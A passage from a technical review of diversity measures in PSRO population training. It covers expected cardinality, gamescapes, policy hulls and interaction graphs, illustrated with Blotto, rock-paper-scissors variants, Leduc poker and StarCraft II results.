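Let M be the table of scores for a population, with one row per agent. The similarity matrix MMᵀ compares every pair of rows. Its entry for two agents is the sum, over all opponents, of the product of their scores. The diversity of the population is

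Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹),

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries.

The agents (5,5,0) and (5,4,1) differ by one troop and have identical rows. All four entries of their similarity matrix are 2, so the formula gives a diversity of 0.8. For (5,5,0) and (0,5,5), the diagonal entries are 2 and the other two are −1, which gives 1.25. On its own, (5,5,0) has a diversity of 0.67, so adding the near-copy (5,4,1) raises diversity by 0.13, while adding the clearly different (0,5,5) raises it by 0.58.

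Expected cardinality is the average size of a randomly drawn group of agents. Each group's probability is proportional to its weight, which is the determinant of its part of the similarity matrix, or 1 for the empty group. Two agents with identical rows have a joint weight of 0, so they are never drawn together. For (5,5,0) and (5,4,1), each agent alone has weight 2 and the pair has weight 0, so the average size is 4/5. For (5,5,0) and (0,5,5), the pair has weight 3, and the average size is 10/8.

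The rank of M, the number of linearly independent rows, is a simpler measure, but Perez Nieves and colleagues point out that it overstates small differences. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays rock 99% of the time and scissors 1% has a slightly different row from one that plays them 98% and 2% of the time. Adding the second agent can raise the rank by one, while expected cardinality hardly changes.

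Expected cardinality also fails to distinguish opposite results from similar ones. Against these opponents, the division (1,4,5) has the opposite results to (5,5,0), yet the two together score 0.8, the same as the near-copies. Reversing the sign of a row never changes the measure, so an agent that always loses adds as much to the score as one that always wins.

The training method is a version of PSRO in which each new agent is trained to maximise its score against the current mixture of opponents, plus a constant τ times the diversity of the enlarged population. A larger τ puts more weight on diversity.

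Perez Nieves and colleagues tested this on Blotto(10,3) over 10 games and measured exploitability. The diverse method was consistently less exploitable than both ordinary PSRO and the rectified method, but they do not quantify the difference in the main text. The test was also small compared with the experiment by Balduzzi and colleagues, which used 1,000 games but did not measure exploitability.

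A larger test used a table of match results between 888 agents from AlphaStar's training. The paper's method approached zero exploitability with fewer than 50 of the agents, while the other methods stopped improving.

### When a larger gamescape does not help

Perez Nieves and colleagues, like Balduzzi and colleagues before them, justified their measure by its connection to the gamescape, the set of score vectors that mixtures of a population's agents can produce. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient to bring a population closer to equilibrium.

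Their counterexample is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player also has a strong version of each move. A strong move beats the ordinary move of the same type and otherwise gets the better of scissors, paper or rock as usual. This player's population contains scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and there are two candidates to add:

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
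|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate 1: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate 2: rock or strong rock, equally often | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |

The opponent's population contains rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two, but not scissors. Strong scissors gets the same scores against these opponents as ordinary scissors, so adding it leaves the gamescape unchanged, while adding the second candidate enlarges it.

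But only strong scissors improves the score the player can guarantee. With the original three strategies, the player can guarantee an average score of 1/5 against any opponent by playing them with probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Adding strong scissors raises this to 1/3, because the player can then play the three strong moves with equal probability. Adding the second candidate leaves it at 1/5, because strong rock does at least as well against every move.

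A gamescape depends on which opponents are in the table, so it can fail to distinguish different strategies. For example, strong scissors differs from ordinary scissors only against a move that the opponent's population lacks. Yao and colleagues add that a bonus for unusual scores can encourage an agent to lose on purpose.

However, not every earlier measure fails on their example. Expected cardinality is slightly higher after adding strong scissors (1.61) than after adding the second candidate (1.59).

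Expected cardinality can also mislead, as an example from Blotto(3,3) shows. Suppose a population contains (2,1,0) and (0,2,1), and new agents play against these two. The least exploitable mixture of the two loses by 1/3 to a best response. The table compares two possible additions to the population.

| Division added | Scores against (2,1,0) and (0,2,1) | Expected cardinality | Exploitability of the best mixture |
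|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 1 | 1/3 |
| (1,1,1) | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (3,0,0) | 0, −1 | 1.17 | 1/3 |

Adding (1,1,1) solves the game, but it ties with both existing agents, so expected cardinality does not change. Adding (3,0,0) raises expected cardinality without making the population harder to exploit. This time, choosing the agent that enlarges the gamescape would have worked better, because only (1,1,1) does so.

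The full training method would avoid this mistake by adding (1,0,2), which scores highest against the population's equilibrium and raises expected cardinality the most, to 1.25. The three agents would then form a cycle that no opponent can exploit.

### Diversity between policies

Yao and colleagues suggest judging a population by its population exploitability, the exploitability of its least exploitable mixture. Unlike the exploitability of the population's own equilibrium, this measure cannot rise when a new agent joins, because the old mixtures are still available. It reaches zero when the population can form an equilibrium of the whole game.

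They also replace the gamescape with the policy hull, the set of all mixtures of the agents themselves, whatever scores those mixtures get. A new agent trains to maximise

score against the opponent's mixture + λ × distance from the nearest mixture in the hull.

The distance compares how likely two policies are to choose each action. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, averaged over the situations that arise in play. To save time, the method samples mixtures from the hull and uses the smallest distance it finds. In Leduc poker, the diversity calculation took 7.9% of the computing time.

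A population whose hull contains another's has equal or lower population exploitability. In the Blotto(3,3) example, adding (3,0,0) enlarges the hull but leaves population exploitability at 1/3. Adding any agent, even one inside the hull, can't raise population exploitability, so being far from the hull shows that an agent is new but doesn't show that it is useful.

Yao and colleagues did not test the method on Blotto. It would have a problem there if it compared probabilities over whole divisions, because the distance ignores how similar two divisions are. An agent that usually played (5,5,0) would be as far from one that usually played (5,4,1) as from one that usually played (0,0,10), provided each spread its remaining probability in the same way.

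A moderate bonus helped considerably in the two games they did test: Leduc poker and a game on a plane with seven peaks, where a player has to stay close to the peaks and also visit all of them.

| Game | No bonus | Best bonus tested | Largest bonus tested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven peaks | 0.409 (λ = 0) | 0.017 (λ = 2) | 0.082 (λ = 50) |
| Leduc poker | 0.590 (λ = 0) | 0.356 (λ = 0.5) | 0.664 (λ = 5) |

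The figures are the exploitability of the final population, so lower is better. In Leduc poker, too large a bonus was worse than no bonus. The right weight differed between the games, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it in advance.

In eight-card Goofspiel, their method won 62% of its games on average against ordinary PSRO, the rectified method and Pipeline PSRO. They left expected cardinality out of the poker comparison because that method did not scale to reinforcement learning.

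### Choosing who trains with whom

Diversity can also come from the choice of training opponents, without a bonus. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) sets these opponents with interaction graphs, in which each point is an agent and each arrow shows how much one agent learns from playing another. The arrows can go one way, so agent A may learn from its games against B while B learns only from its games against C. All the agents train at the same time, whereas PSRO usually trains each new agent against finished ones.

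They compared nine graphs, five with fixed arrows and four whose arrows changed with the results. In the changing graphs, for example, each agent trained only against those that were beating it or only against those it was beating.

One of the test games was Blotto with 100 troops, seven battlefields and the majority payoff. A player can divide the troops in about 1.7 billion ways, and each population had just four agents. For each graph, Garnelo and colleagues trained 15 populations and kept the ten with the highest effective diversity.

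In Blotto, populations with higher effective diversity tended to perform better against other trained populations. Graphs that allowed cycles produced more diversity than those that gave every agent the same opponents, because agents with the same goal tended to converge on the same strategy. The hierarchical cycle, in which three agents train in a circle and a fourth trains against all of them, worked well in games like rock-paper-scissors but less well in Blotto. Graphs that adapted to the results did well in both. The Blotto results are plotted without printed values.

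This is a correlation among populations already selected for diversity. The test also could not measure how exploitable the populations were, because Blotto was too large for a full set of strong opponents.

The printed numbers come from StarCraft II, where the link between diversity and performance largely disappeared.

| Graph | Opponents for each agent | Win rate of best agent | Unit types used | Diversity |
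|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All-to-all | Every agent, including itself | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| Hierarchical cycle | The next agent in a circle, or everyone for the fourth agent | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| Self-play | Its own past version | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| Rectified | Equilibrium agents that it beats, or itself if it is outside the equilibrium | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| Cycle | The next agent in a circle | 30% | 74% | 12% |

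Diversity here means how much the two most similar agents differed in the units they built. Self-play produced no diversity, but its best agent won almost as often as the best agent from the most diverse population. The cycle produced more diversity than self-play but much weaker play.

The win rate averages one agent's results against a fixed set of test opponents, so it doesn't measure the benefit of being able to choose among several agents. Every population had a win rate of zero when the test side could choose its strongest opponent, so covering more unit types had not made any of them hard to exploit.

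Garnelo and colleagues also found that agents became less exploitable when they trained against stronger opponents, and better at exploiting others when they trained against weaker ones. Training against weaker opponents can leave an agent specialising in beating strategies that no good player would use.

### Diversity in PSRO since 2025

Recent results suggest that diversity is more useful for finding candidate agents than for deciding which to keep. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the policy-distance bonus on 13-card Goofspiel, using four ways of choosing the mixture that new agents train against. The table shows the estimated population exploitability after about 154 million steps of play.

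| Mixture of opponents | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equilibrium of the population | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Projected replicator dynamics, which keeps every agent in the mixture | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| α-Rank, which weights agents by where play settles as players switch to better replies | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| All agents equally | 0.230 | 0.149 |

The bonus lowered exploitability with three of the four mixtures, but the differences for the equilibrium and α-Rank mixtures were small compared with the variation between runs. The reductions also appeared only later in training. After 19 million steps, the populations trained with the bonus were still more exploitable with all four mixtures.

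All of these figures are well above the 0.046 that Zhang and colleagues reached with their own method, which keeps the candidate that leaves the population least exploitable. In the Blotto(3,3) example, it would choose (1,1,1) over (3,0,0). Adding a diversity bonus while training the candidates improved results further in Leduc poker, with smaller or inconsistent gains in other games. A bonus does less harm in this method because the selection step can discard agents that are merely unusual.

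A population may not need to keep every style it discovers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, found that playing agents against one another to fill in the payoff table took the most computation in PSRO. Their version skips this step and keeps only a limited number of strategies. It was less exploitable than the methods they compared it with. But a population that discards old strategies may be less useful as a set of test opponents.

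Researchers still use Blotto to test PSRO. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model rewrite the code that chooses PSRO's mixtures. The model could write one rule for training new agents and another for choosing the final strategy, since the best mixture for finding new agents may not be the hardest to exploit.

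The language model developed its rules on four games. Li and colleagues then tested whether the rules worked in 14 unfamiliar games, including Blotto. Across all 18 games, the new algorithm was competitive with the best human designs. A simpler version, without many of the model's additions, generalized better to new games.

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) uses Blotto to study a different kind of diversity, among teammates. In its analysis, a team of colonels with equal, divisible armies faces an opponent with a fixed mixed strategy. If the colonels' troops add up on each battlefield, the team gains nothing from dividing their armies differently. For example, two colonels who each split their army evenly between two battlefields produce the same totals as two who each send their whole army to a different one.

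Specialising helps if troops from different colonels fight less effectively together, unless the best plan is for all colonels to send all their troops to the same battlefield. Variety can also matter when troops are indivisible, because two colonels with one troop each can cover two battlefields only if they choose different ones.
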